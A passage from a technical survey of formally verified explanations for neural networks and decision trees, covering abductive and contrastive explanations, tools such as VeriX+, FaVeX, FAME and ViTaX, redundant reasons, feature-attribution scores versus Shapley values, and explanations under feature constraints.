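Two approaches from 2023 built on these ideas. VeriX, by Wu, Wu and Barrett, applied the deletion algorithm to images. Bassan and Katz reused results from earlier calls and derived bounds on the size of explanations. VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, tests pixels in batches by binary search and puts them in a better order. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) rates VeriX+ as the best of these tools and the method of Bassan and Katz as much slower. This judgment carries some weight because Bassan and Katz co-authored the paper. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) puts the largest networks for which VeriX and VeriX+ can find provably minimal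 explanations at 20 to 60 ReLUs. On larger networks, the tools return sufficient sets that may not be minimal.

### When most queries time out

De Palma and colleagues' tool, FaVeX, saves time by reusing results from earlier calls. It starts with large batches of inputs and halves any batch it cannot free. Once it reaches a single input it cannot free, it switches to testing inputs one at a time. When it searches for an adversarial example, it starts from the previous search's closest miss and changes only the newly freed input. It can also reuse the cases that an earlier call split the problem into.

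Testing one pixel per call took 183 seconds on average for a network with 20 ReLUs that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, with ε = 0.1. Binary search took 65 seconds and FaVeX took 21. All three kept about 71 of the 784 pixels. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, the time for a network of the same size fell from 518 to 26 seconds. Most of the improvement on these small networks came from the faster search for adversarial examples.

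The order in which inputs are freed also affects the size of the explanation. On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, explanations averaged 852 pixels with VeriX's order and 287 with FaVeX's. FaVeX first frees the pixels that, according to the verifier's bounds, can reduce the margin least.

For convolutional networks with tens or hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, the verifier found no adversarial examples with 60 seconds per query, in runs that took up to seven hours per image. Every pixel in these explanations was there because a query had timed out, so none was shown to be necessary. For the largest digit network, such an explanation covered 452 of 784 pixels.

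De Palma and colleagues therefore propose a "verifier-optimal" explanation, which separates the kept inputs into two groups. The first contains the inputs for which the verifier found an adversarial example. Inputs whose queries timed out go into a second, "unknown" group and may also move in all later queries, which enlarges the region and makes adversarial examples easier to find. If no query times out, the result is an ordinary distance-restricted AXp.

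| Network and data | Method | Pixels kept | With an adversarial example | Unresolved | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 ReLUs, digits | standard | 248 | 0 | 248 | 45 min |
| | verifier-optimal | 255 | 160 | 94 | 10 min |
| 230,000 ReLUs, digits | standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 4.0 h |
| | verifier-optimal | 457 | 207 | 249 | 1.2 h |
| 230,000 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 7.1 h |
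| | verifier-optimal | 733 | 467 | 266 | 1.8 h |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. The radius was 0.25 for the digits and 16/255, about 0.06, for the photographs. The averages cover ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one.

The adversarial examples in a verifier-optimal explanation prove less than those in an ordinary AXp, because they may also change unknown inputs, which the final explanation holds fixed. In De Palma and colleagues' introductory example, a breast cancer classifier with nine inputs, the standard run keeps inputs 6, 7 and 9 and proves that input 8 can be free. The verifier-optimal run keeps inputs 6, 7, 8 and 9 and puts input 8 in the group with adversarial examples. An input in that group may therefore be unnecessary. The group would be an AXp by itself only if all the unknown inputs could safely be free as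 well, which the verifier could not determine.

### Discarding many inputs at once

FAME does not need to process inputs in a particular order, because it uses bounds to free whole groups of them at once. Inputs that pass when tested separately cannot always be freed together. In the example network with ε = 1, each of the four inputs can be freed on its own without changing the class, but freeing all four allows the class to change.

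FAME instead uses the linear bounds to compute the most each input could reduce the margin, and it frees inputs as long as their combined reductions stay within the margin. In the example network at ε = 1, the margin is 3.5 and the maximum reductions for inputs 1 to 4 are 2, 1, 1 and 1. FAME starts with the smallest reductions and frees inputs 2, 3 and 4, which total 3. Freeing input 1 would raise the total to 5, so the explanation is {1}. The computed reductions are exact for a single neuron but only upper limits in a deeper network, where FAME may keep an input unnecessarily but never frees one without proof.

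With two classes, freeing the inputs that use the least of the budget first gives the largest group that the bounds allow. With more classes, each rival class has its own budget, and finding the largest group becomes an NP-hard packing problem. FAME uses a shortcut that computes the largest share of any rival's budget that each input would use, then frees the input for which this share is smallest. In a single round, the shortcut kept at most about nine more pixels on average than an exact optimizer and took roughly a tenth of the time.

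The bounds are too loose if all inputs can change at once. FAME therefore computes them for a region in which at most m inputs may differ from the original, and uses them to free a group of at most m inputs. It then recomputes the bounds with this group free and a new limit on the remaining inputs, and repeats this until it can free no more groups. Next, it tests each remaining input with the same bounds. An optional last stage passes the result to VeriX+, which uses the exact verifier Marabou to remove any inputs that are still unnecessary.

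Boumazouza and colleagues compared the tools on a laptop-class processor, with a radius of 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, bounds only | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s | 224 pixels, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s | 114 pixels, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s | 333 pixels, 9.3 s |
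| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s | 322 pixels, 138.1 s |

FAME's bounds alone often gave a smaller set than VeriX+, even though only the VeriX+ set is meant to be minimal. This can happen because one decision can have subset-minimal explanations of very different sizes. Boumazouza and colleagues describe FAME's explanations as consistently smaller, but those for the fully connected traffic-sign network were larger. For that network, a single round left 243 pixels on average and several rounds left 333, although further rounds should only free more pixels. The two averages may cover different images.

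### Asking about one rival class

Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, argue that some errors deserve more attention than others. For example, mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is more dangerous than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. Their tool, ViTaX, lets the user choose the rival class. It ranks the inputs by how strongly they affect that rival's output, then finds the longest run of top-ranked inputs that can all move by up to ε without the rival overtaking the predicted class. It does this by binary search, which takes about ten verifier calls for a 784-pixel image.

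ViTaX reports the inputs that may change, unlike an AXp, which lists the inputs that stay fixed. Within the radius, fixing the inputs outside the reported set rules out a change to the chosen rival class, but a third class could still win. In the example network at ε = 1, input 1 ranks first. Inputs 1 and 2 can both fall to 0 without changing the class, but inputs 1, 2 and 3 cannot all do so, so ViTaX would report {1,2}. The fixed inputs, {3,4}, happen to form an AXp here. On an image, the fixed set is unlikely to be minimal, because ViTaX never checks whether lower-ranked pixels could also change.

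Because of this difference, the two methods' pixel counts are not directly comparable. On a digit network, ViTaX took 12 seconds and reported 121 pixels, while VeriX took 700 seconds and reported 472. On a traffic-sign network, ViTaX took 47 seconds and reported 31 pixels, while VeriX took 1,536 seconds and reported 765. VeriX counts the pixels it holds fixed, and by that measure ViTaX's guarantee for the digit network depends on about 663 pixels. Wang and colleagues nevertheless present ViTaX's lower counts as more concise explanations. ViTaX is much faster mainly because it makes far fewer calls, and also because it has to rule out only one rival.

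### Current limits of scale

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. According to De Palma and colleagues, the leading entries rely on fast linear bounds, sometimes with extra constraints that tighten them. Boumazouza and colleagues say that graphics processors have become indispensable for large networks, which puts explainers tied to Marabou at a disadvantage because Marabou runs only on ordinary processors. They used FAME to explain decisions of ResNet-2B, a network from the competition's benchmarks with shortcut connections between layers, but note that the bounds become less precise as networks get deeper.

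An explanation may need hundreds of proofs, so it still takes much more computation than a proof about one region. De Palma and colleagues estimate that explaining one image takes on the order of an hour for networks with tens of millions of parameters. Their largest networks had special training that makes them easier to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to explain. Their experiments cover only ReLU networks and small images. They expect text to require substantial changes to the methods, because words, unlike pixel values, cannot vary continuously.

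None of this progress carries over to explanations without a radius, the harder problem on which Marques-Silva's 2026 overview found no improvement.

### Whether a small radius explains the decision

Tools with a radius scale better partly because they solve an easier problem, though arguably the wrong one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.05 lets a black pixel become only a very dark gray. A tool that frees this pixel has proved that faint noise there does not change the class, but a white stroke in the same place still might. The explanation therefore describes the network's resistance to noise and may reveal little about why it recognized a particular digit.

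The problem is most obvious when the decision is robust at the chosen radius, because the AXp is then empty. In the example network, this happens at any ε below 0.7, even though the class depends on the inputs. Boumazouza and colleagues average their results only over images that are not robust at their radius, since the others would have empty explanations.

Huang and Marques-Silva regard the restriction to nearby points as an advantage. Informal explanation tools are often said to describe a model's behavior near an input, and the radius gives "near" an exact meaning. They interpret a distance-restricted AXp as a minimal reason why the model has no adversarial example within ε, and say users should choose ε according to the coverage or robustness they need. De Palma and colleagues think some such limit is necessary for meaningful explanations of complex models. The 2018 experiments on digit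 images give this view some support, since the unrestricted AXps were long.

This defense is convincing when the radius matches a disturbance that can occur. An engineer who knows how much noise a camera produces can use the AXp to find a set of pixels that, if protected from noise, are enough to keep the classification stable. The defense is much weaker for a loan application, where the applicant wants to know what the decision depends on and incomes differ by far more than a few percent. The effect of using a single radius for all inputs also depends on how the developer scaled them, so a change of 0.05 could mean two years of age and several thousand dollars of income. A small radius excludes many unrealistic inputs, but excluding impossible combinations of small changes requires other restrictions.

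Computing explanations at several radii is more informative than using only one. In the example network, the empty set stops being sufficient at radius 0.7, which measures how robust the decision is. At 0.8, each of the four inputs suffices alone, so they look equally important. At 0.875, inputs 2, 3 and 4 no longer suffice alone, but input 1 suffices however far the others move.

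## When redundant evidence gives many sufficient reasons

An input often contains more evidence than a model's decision requires. A spam filter may find six suspicious words in an email when two would be enough, and neighboring pixels in an image carry much the same information. Many subsets of the features can then guarantee the decision, and each minimal one is an AXp. Anyone reporting an explanation must either pick one AXp or summarize them all.

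### Why the numbers grow

Suppose a decision requires m items of evidence, and each item appears in two inputs, either of which is enough. An AXp has to fix one copy of every item, so there are 2^m AXps. A CXp has to change both copies of a single item, so there are only m CXps. The earlier network with 20 pairs of inputs therefore has 1,048,576 AXps and 20 CXps. Adding a third copy of every item would raise the number of AXps to 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion, and leave the number of CXps at 20. Reporting only minimum-size AXps wouldn't help, because every AXp has exactly 20 members. If instead any one complete pair is enough for the decision, there are m AXps and 2^m CXps.

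A classifier that counts votes can have many AXps and many CXps. Suppose it predicts class 1 exactly when at least k of its 21 inputs are 1, and all 21 are. Any k inputs form an AXp, and any 22 − k inputs form a CXp, because changing them leaves only k − 1 inputs equal to 1.

| Votes required | AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1 |
| 2 | 210 | 21 |
| 11 (majority) | 352,716 | 352,716 |
| 21 | 1 | 21 |

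Trained models can have even more. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* reports a single handwritten digit with 482,185,073,664 AXps, and some of them have very different pixels. The experiments covered 90 data sets, with up to 100 decisions for each of ten trees per data set. These are medians per decision for five of them:

| Data set | AXps | Minimum-size AXps | CXps | Inputs in every AXp | Inputs in at least one AXp |
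|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending) | 16 | 2 | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Recidivism | 10,387 | 2 | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Spambase (spam) | 15,712 | 4 | 50 | 9 | 68 |
| Digits, 3 or 8 | 14,849,376 | 32 | 62 | 8 | 93.5 |
| Lending (loans) | 459,258,918,095,775 | 3 | 157 | 8 | 226 |

The "inputs" here are the yes-or-no conditions that a tree tests, such as whether an income is above a threshold. The loan trees used more than 1,100 on average. Several conditions can test the same number, and each counts as a separate input, which probably creates much of the redundancy. Ignatiev and colleagues' tree ensembles averaged fewer than 20 AXps per decision on loan and recidivism data. The number of AXps therefore depends partly on how the developer divides the evidence into inputs.

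### Different reasons that are all true

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) uses a loan model that approves applicants who meet any of three conditions: they are over 20 and want the loan for education, they have a credit score above 700, or they have more than 50,000 in the bank. A 30-year-old who wants the loan for education, has a credit score of 750 and has 60,000 in the bank meets all three, so the AXps are {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}.

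No two of these AXps share an input, so they point to entirely different evidence. All three can still be correct, because an AXp means only that its inputs guarantee the decision, not that they are the only evidence for it. The same is true of {1} and {2,3} in the example network.

A reader who sees only one AXp may draw false conclusions from it. Biradar and colleagues point out that an applicant who receives only {age, purpose} cannot tell whether the credit score played any role, or whether it matters more than age. The applicant may also wrongly assume that the model would have rejected the loan for a different purpose. Likewise, someone who sees only {2,3} for the example network learns nothing about input 1, and may wrongly expect the class to change if input 2 falls to 0.

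A different kind of statement can reveal the backup evidence. Darwiche and Hirth define sentences of the form "the decision would stick even if A, because B". To test one, a program changes the inputs named in A and checks that B is the only AXp of the new instance. In the example network, the class would stay at 1 even if inputs 2 and 3 were 0, because input 1 is 1. It would also stay at 1 even if inputs 1 and 4 were 0, because inputs 2 and 3 are 1. (Whether the inputs jointly overdetermine the class in a causal sense is a further question.)

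### What a selected reason can hide

When several AXps are correct, an organization can choose the one that suits it best. Darwiche and Hirth do not discuss this kind of selection, but their results on bias show how much it can hide. Like Liu and Lorini after them, they call a decision biased if changing only protected features could alter it. They call a classifier biased if it makes a biased decision for at least one possible applicant.

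One of their admissions classifiers uses the entrance exam, first-time application, grades, work experience and whether the applicant comes from a rich hometown, which is the protected feature. An applicant called Robin has all five characteristics, and her admission has five AXps:

- exam, first application and grades;
- exam, first application and work experience;
- exam, grades and hometown;
- exam, hometown and work experience;
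- grades, hometown and work experience.

The college could report "exam, first application and grades" and never mention the hometown. Robin would have no grounds to complain about her own case, since she would be admitted whatever her hometown. But another applicant, Scott, differs from her only in having applied before, and he would be rejected if he came from a poorer town.

Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every AXp contains a protected feature, and that a classifier is biased if even one AXp of one decision contains a protected feature. Choosing which AXp to report therefore cannot hide a biased decision from someone who knows which features are protected, but it can hide a biased classifier or which protected feature is involved. In another of their examples, the AXps for an applicant called Bob are {grades, gender} and {grades, hometown}, so a college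 could admit to using one protected feature and leave out the other.

Such a selection is easy to make because the deletion algorithm frees an input whenever the others are enough. A college that tests the hometown first will get an AXp without it if one exists, and every verifier call in that run will be correct. Testing a feature last, however, does not guarantee that the AXp will include it. In the example network, input 2 belongs to two AXps, but the order 3, 4, 1, 2 returns {1}. An auditor should therefore ask directly whether any AXp contains the feature, or at least require the organization to fix its testing order before it sees the decisions.

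Biradar and colleagues mention earlier work that selects an AXp according to stated preferences. This can make explanations more useful, but the problem remains if the organization being audited sets the preferences. Requiring a minimum-size AXp leaves less room for selection, and decisions in the decision-tree experiments usually had only a few. But some decisions had more than 10,000 minimum-size AXps, and size is a poor guide to what an auditor needs. In the loan example, {credit score} and {bank balance} are both minimum-size, and reporting only one hides the other and the role of age and purpose.

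### Inputs in every reason and inputs in some reason

A summary can avoid choosing among AXps by listing the inputs that appear in every AXp, usually called necessary, or those that appear in at least one, called relevant. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) gives a film recommendation example in which the AXps are {duration, rating} and {duration, year}. Duration is necessary, while rating and year are only relevant.

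Capdevielle and Cifuentes point out that necessary inputs are easy to find even in a neural network, since they are exactly the one-member CXps. If an input has ten possible values, running the network on the other nine shows whether the input is necessary, without any solver. An input that ranges over an interval has too many values to try, but one verifier query in which only that input is free can check it.

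Redundancy tends to remove inputs from this list. If every item of evidence has a second copy, no single change alters the decision, so the list is empty. This happens with the example network, the network with 20 pairs and the loan applicant.

The list of relevant inputs has the opposite weakness. All four inputs of the example network are relevant, so the list does not separate input 1, which suffices alone, from the inputs that suffice only with another. It also omits the combinations, so it does not show whether any AXp contains both gender and postcode. For decision trees, Capdevielle and Cifuentes give an algorithm that decides this in polynomial time for a pair of inputs, but they prove that the problem is NP-complete if the group of inputs can be of any size. Deciding whether a single input is relevant is easy for trees but NP-complete for free binary decision diagrams, which are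 like trees except that branches can rejoin.

### Describing all the reasons at once

The CXps are enough to reconstruct all the AXps. When the redundancy consists of copies, they are also a much shorter description. For the digits in the table above, a median of 62 CXps replaces almost 15 million AXps, and half of the decisions had typical CXps of about three pixels. The CXps also show directly which features could be changed to alter the decision. However, they don't immediately answer "why this class?", because the reader has to work out which sets of features include at least one feature from every CXp.

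For some models, the shortest CXps are also easier to compute than the shortest AXps. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) gives an algorithm that lists all the shortest CXps in time polynomial in the size of the input and output. The algorithm works for a broad class of formulas, including those that describe decisions of decision trees. Finding even one shortest AXp is hard for the same class.

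For a majority vote, both lists are long, but a formula can still be short. Joining all AXps with "or" gives a formula that Darwiche and Hirth call the complete reason. It has many equivalent forms, some far shorter than the list of AXps. For one applicant with two AXps, it simplifies to "passed the exam, and either applied before or has work experience".

Their method starts from a circuit equivalent to the classifier, in which each "or" gate makes a decision on one input. The gate has the form (x AND A) OR (NOT x AND B), so A determines the result if x is 1 and B determines it if x is 0. The method then takes two steps:

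1. Add a third option, A AND B, to every such gate. This does not change the function, because if A and B are both true, the result is true whatever x is.
2. Replace every condition that the instance does not meet with "false".

For the example network, let M stand for "at least two of inputs 2, 3 and 4 are 1". A decision on input 1 gives (x1 AND true) OR (NOT x1 AND M), and the added option is M. At (1,1,1,1), NOT x1 is false, so the result is x1 OR M, which covers all four AXps. Without the added option, the result would be only x1, which omits the other three AXps.

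Both steps take time proportional to the size of the circuit, regardless of how many AXps there are. A circuit for a majority vote of 21 inputs needs only 121 decisions, one for each combination of up to ten "yes" and up to ten "no" votes counted so far. From the resulting circuit, a program can quickly find the necessary inputs or check whether a decision is biased, without listing any AXps.

Building the first circuit is the difficult part. Darwiche and Hirth's method applies to yes-or-no inputs, and they cite ways to compile some types of neural networks. Checking whether a set is sufficient is easy on such a circuit but coNP-complete for ReLU networks, so no compiler can be fast on every network unless P = NP. A person could not read a large circuit, so it is useful mainly to a program that answers questions about the decision.

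### Scoring inputs by how often they appear

A score for each input is easier to read than a circuit. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, define formal feature attribution (FFA) as the share of AXps that contain a given input:

FFA(i) = (number of AXps containing i) / (number of AXps).

*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* introduced the same share in 2021 as "explanatory importance". Yu and colleagues give an example from a model that predicts whether a person earns less than 50,000 dollars. The AXps are {education, working hours} and {education, marital status}, so education scores 1 and the other two features score 0.5. LIME and SHAP both gave a nonzero score to the person's family relationship, which appears in no AXp, and neither ranked education first.

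An input's FFA is the percentage of explanations that contain it, not a measure of how strongly it supports the decision. In the example network, input 1 guarantees class 1 on its own but appears in only one of the four AXps, so its FFA is 0.25. Each of the other inputs appears in two and scores 0.5. Yu and colleagues consider FFA easy to explain to non-experts because it is simply a percentage, but a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of support.

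Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an input in many short AXps arguably matters more than one in equally many long ones. Their weighted version therefore counts an AXp with n members as 1/n. Biradar and colleagues independently studied the same two measures, without dividing by the total number of AXps, and named them after the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices of voting power. They also propose a responsibility index, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest AXp containing the input. One can also calculate the share of CXps instead of AXps.

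| Score in the example network | Input 1 | Inputs 2, 3 and 4, each |
|---|---|---|
| FFA | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Weighted FFA | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Responsibility index | 1 | 0.50 |
| Share of CXps | 1 | 0.67 |

Weighting by size only produces a tie here, and it fails when there is more redundancy. Suppose the network had ten inputs of weight 1 instead of three. Any two of them would suffice, which gives 45 sufficient reasons, and input 1 alone would be the 46th. Input 1's FFA would fall to 1/46, or about 0.02, while each weaker input would score 9/46, or about 0.20. Weighting would lower the weaker inputs' scores only to about 0.10, so the added weak evidence would put input 1 last in the ranking even though it still suffices by itself.

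The responsibility index avoids this but ignores how many AXps an input belongs to, so an input in one pair scores the same as an input in a thousand pairs. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores (2024)* reports that it is harder to construct simple examples in which the Deegan-Packel score is clearly unsatisfactory, but shows that the score still lacks some desirable properties.

Biradar and colleagues justify their indices with axioms, conditions that a good score should meet. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices share three of their four axioms: renumbering the inputs must not matter, an input in no AXp must score 0, and an input that belongs to more AXps must not score lower. The fourth fixes the sum of all scores. If the sum must equal the total number of memberships (7 in the example network), only the Holler-Packel index qualifies. If it must equal the number of AXps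 (4), only the Deegan-Packel index does. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens (2021)* had already found that changing this sum alone selects a different index. The axioms show what the choice between the indices depends on, but there is no obvious reason to prefer one sum to the other.

Every score of this kind also loses information about which inputs appear together in an explanation. In the network with 20 pairs, all 40 inputs have an FFA of 0.5. Someone who picked 20 of them as the most important might choose both copies of ten items and neither copy of the other ten, and this set would not guarantee the prediction.

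### Computing the shares

Computing FFA exactly is a counting problem. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that counting the AXps that contain a given input is #P-complete even for decision trees. The class #P contains problems that ask how many solutions exist, and its hardest members are generally considered harder than NP-complete problems. In *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) show that computing FFA is #P-hard even from a complete list of CXps that each have only two members. If each input is drawn as a point and each CXp as a line joining its two inputs, the AXps are the minimal sets of points that touch every line. Counting these sets is simple if the lines are separate, as in the network with 20 pairs, but can be hard if they share points.

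Exact counting was usually fast for actual decision trees. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* encodes the AXps in a formula that has one solution per AXp and counts the solutions without listing them. With a limit of 100 seconds per decision, counting always finished on 87 of the 90 data sets, with a median time of at most one second.

More complex models require approximating FFA. The enumeration loop can stop at any time, and the AXps found so far give an estimate. Yu and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of running the loop on boosted trees with 25 to 40 trees per class. They explained 75 decisions about digits, chest X-rays, news headlines and tweets. They shrank the images to 10 by 10 pixels because the comparison required exact FFA values, which were too hard to compute at the original size.

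| Search strategy | Average time to the exact FFA |
|---|---|
| Search for AXps | 3,255 s |
| Search for CXps | 19,312 s |
| Start with CXps, then switch to AXps | 3,510 s |

Searching for CXps gave better estimates at first than searching directly for AXps, but took about six times as long to finish. When a proposed CXp fails, the program shrinks the inputs outside it to an AXp, and these AXps are more varied than those from a direct search. But on average, the direct search had a smaller error after about 4% of the slowest strategy's running time. The combined strategy switches when the recent CXps are much smaller than the recent AXps or when their size stabilizes, and it stayed close to the better of the other two for most of the run.

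Individual decisions can differ greatly from these averages. The direct search took about two seconds on one decision and more than eight hours on another. Anyone who stops such a long search early has no exact value to compare with the estimate, and good average accuracy on smaller problems does not guarantee that this estimate is accurate.

### The dispute over Shapley values

SHAP, the best-known alternative to these scores, approximates Shapley values. Computing them exactly involves fixing the inputs at their actual values one at a time, letting the rest vary, and recording how the network's average output changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is the change from fixing that input, averaged over all possible orders.

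Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, argues that even exact Shapley values are misleading. One of his examples is a function of four binary inputs at the instance (0,0,1,1), where the class is 0. The AXps are {1,2} and {2,4}, so input 3 is irrelevant and input 4 is relevant. But the Shapley values of inputs 1 to 4 are −0.125, −0.333, 0.083 and 0, so the irrelevant input gets a nonzero score and a relevant one gets 0.

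Both results follow from averaging. Fixing input 3 at 1 raises the average output from 0.375 to 0.5, although no AXp contains that input. Fixing input 4 raises the average in some cases and lowers it by the same amount in others, so the effects cancel. An input can therefore score 0 even when it helps to guarantee the decision.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they describe average effects and are not meant to test sufficiency. The example is still a good reason not to use them to rule out the influence of a protected feature, but it does not show that average effects are uninteresting or that counting AXps measures importance better. In the example network, with all inputs equally likely to be 0 or 1, the Shapley value is about 0.094 for input 1 and about 0.052 for each other input, so Shapley values rank input 1 first, while FFA ranks it last.

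SHAP and LIME are also vulnerable because they rely on sampling. A developer can build a biased model that appears unbiased on the artificial points these tools create. Biradar and colleagues report that their indices, which do not use sampling, revealed model biases that SHAP and LIME missed.

Another option is to keep Shapley's formula and change what it averages. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* describes the various scores in a common framework, in which a function first assigns a value to every set of inputs. If that value is 1 for sufficient sets and 0 for all others, Shapley's formula gives every irrelevant input a score of 0 and every relevant one a positive score. In the example network, input 1 would score 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. However, deciding whether a score is above 0 is then equivalent to deciding whether the input is relevant, which is hard for neural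 networks.

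## Excluding impossible inputs and tolerating rare failures

An AXp must hold even for combinations of values that never occur, so it may include features only to rule out those combinations. Limiting the domain to a radius around the instance removes many of these impossible cases, but it also removes realistic inputs that lie farther away. Constraints between features remove only the impossible ones. A probabilistic guarantee keeps every input in the domain but lets the decision change for a small share of them.

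### Adding constraints to the definition

A constraint is a statement that every possible case satisfies, such as "exactly one of the twelve month variables is 1". Given constraints C, a set S is sufficient when

for every x ∈ F that satisfies C: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S, then κ(x) = c.

Suppose inputs 3 and 4 of the example network are always equal. Holding x3 at 1 then keeps x4 at 1 too, so the weighted sum is at least 2 and the class stays at 1. The AXps at (1,1,1,1) become {1}, {3} and {4}. Input 2 is no longer in any AXp, because {2} alone is not sufficient and each pair that contained it also contains input 3 or 4, which is now sufficient alone. The only CXp is {1,3,4}. The other two former CXps, {1,2,3} and {1,2,4}, required changing one of inputs 3 and 4 without the other, which is now impossible.

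Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, reduce this problem to the unconstrained one. If φ is the formula for the decision, the constrained reasons are the ordinary reasons for "C implies φ", which is true at every impossible input, so an impossible input can never be a counterexample. Using "C and φ" instead would treat impossible inputs as class 0, so every reason would also have to guarantee that the constraints hold. In the example network, {3,4} would then be the only AXp.

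Constraints never lengthen the shortest reason. A set sufficient for all inputs is also sufficient for the possible ones, so every unconstrained AXp contains a constrained AXp. In one of Gorji and Rubin's examples, a company uses a classifier to choose graduates for interviews. For a student who took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic, the only unconstrained reason consists of all three facts. The university requires students to take probability before artificial intelligence, so the constrained reason can leave probability out.

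Constraints can raise or lower the number of reasons. The number fell from four to three in the example network, but rose in both of Gorji and Rubin's case studies. One study used a decision tree that predicts recovery from a head injury, with constraints that gave each patient exactly one age group and one value for every other categorical feature. One patient had a single reason without the constraints and eight with them, although only two of the eight differed in which possible patients they covered. The shorter of these two specifies the patient's age group, while the longer only excludes two other age groups and so applies to more patients. Gorji and Rubin see no general grounds for preferring a shorter reason to a broader one, so they return both.

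The other case study used a tree that predicts whether X has won a game of tic-tac-toe. Without constraints, the prediction for one board had eight reasons. Ruling out squares with both an X and an O raised the number to 11, and requiring the players to take turns, with X first, raised it to 46. One of the 46 consists of three empty squares and one O, although the prediction is that X has won.

### Reasons that come from the constraints

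A reason for X's win that mentions no X is correct only because of the rules of the game. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, argue that many constrained AXps are unhelpful in this way. In one of their examples, a classifier has two inputs, but its output depends only on input 1, and it gives class 1 when that input is 0. The combination (1,0) is impossible, so input 1 must be 0 whenever input 2 is 0. So {2} is an AXp at (0,0), even though the output doesn't depend on input 2. Cooper and Amgoud call such a reason superfluous.

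They call a reason redundant if a broader one covers every case it covers. Suppose a classifier accepts anyone who is a woman or is pregnant, and only women can be pregnant. A pregnant woman's acceptance has two AXps, {woman} and {pregnant}, but {pregnant} is redundant because {woman} covers everyone it covers.

There can also be exponentially many such reasons. Suppose a classifier uses only input 21, and input 21 is 1 exactly when at least ten of the other 20 inputs are 1. If all inputs are 1, any ten of those 20 form an AXp. The decision has 184,756 of these AXps in addition to {21}, which is the only AXp that includes the input the classifier uses.

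To remedy this, Cooper and Amgoud compare reasons by coverage, the set of possible inputs to which a reason applies. They discard a reason if another covers all the same inputs and more. This leaves one reason in each of the three examples: {1}, {woman} and {21}. But finding a reason this way is computationally much harder. Examining only a sample of the possible inputs takes far less computation, though the explanations of different decisions may then be inconsistent with one another.

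Comparing coverage cannot show which of two identical inputs a classifier uses. If a classifier used only input 3, and input 4 always had the same value, {3} and {4} would cover the same cases and both would be kept. Gorji and Rubin accept this kind of result because they require that reasons not depend on what the model does with impossible inputs. Two models that differ only on impossible inputs therefore have the same reasons, even if one uses gender and the other uses a form of address that always matches it.

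This can mislead an auditor. Suppose a lender's model uses gender, and the title on the application form always matches it. With this constraint, gender can never change alone, so the CXp is {gender, title} instead of {gender}. This CXp no longer consists entirely of protected features, so a biased decision would look unbiased unless the auditor also listed title as protected. Such constraints are better left out when the goal is to find out which inputs a model uses. They are more appropriate for telling applicants which changes are possible.

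### Learning constraints from data

Experts can write down some constraints, but rarely all of them. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extract constraints from the training data. Their program removes the column of class labels and treats each value of each remaining feature as a class to predict. A MaxSAT solver then lists minimal if-then rules that hold in the data without exception, such as "if relationship is husband, then status is married". On 62 versions of 24 public data sets, with rules limited to five conditions, this gave about 1,960 rules per data set. Extraction took less than 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 versions.

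The verifier treats the rules as extra constraints in every query, so the earlier algorithms still work. Yu and colleagues prove that AXps and CXps remain each other's minimal hitting sets, provided the instance itself satisfies the rules. They tested decision lists, boosted trees and binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. These are the average sizes of the smallest explanations for the neural networks:

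| Data set | AXp without rules | AXp with rules | CXp without rules | CXp with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Lending (loans) | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

The average time to compute one AXp for a neural network also fell, from 196 to 152 milliseconds, while the time for a CXp rose from 179 to 199.

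CXps grow when rules exclude impossible inputs, because some of the small changes they describe would produce such inputs. In one example, a model predicts a low income for a man recorded as separated and "not in family". Without rules, {status} is a CXp, since changing the status to "married" alters the prediction. But in these data, every man who is "not in family" is separated, so the CXp becomes {status, relationship}. In extreme cases, the smallest CXp for a neural network grew from two features to 13. Every CXp found under the rules contains one found without them, but some CXps found without rules are not contained in any found under them. For example, suppose a classifier determines whether the number of 1s among inputs a, b and c is odd, and a always equals b. At (1,1,1), the CXps without this rule are {a}, {b} and {c}. With the rule, only {c} remains, because changing a and b together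 never affects the result.

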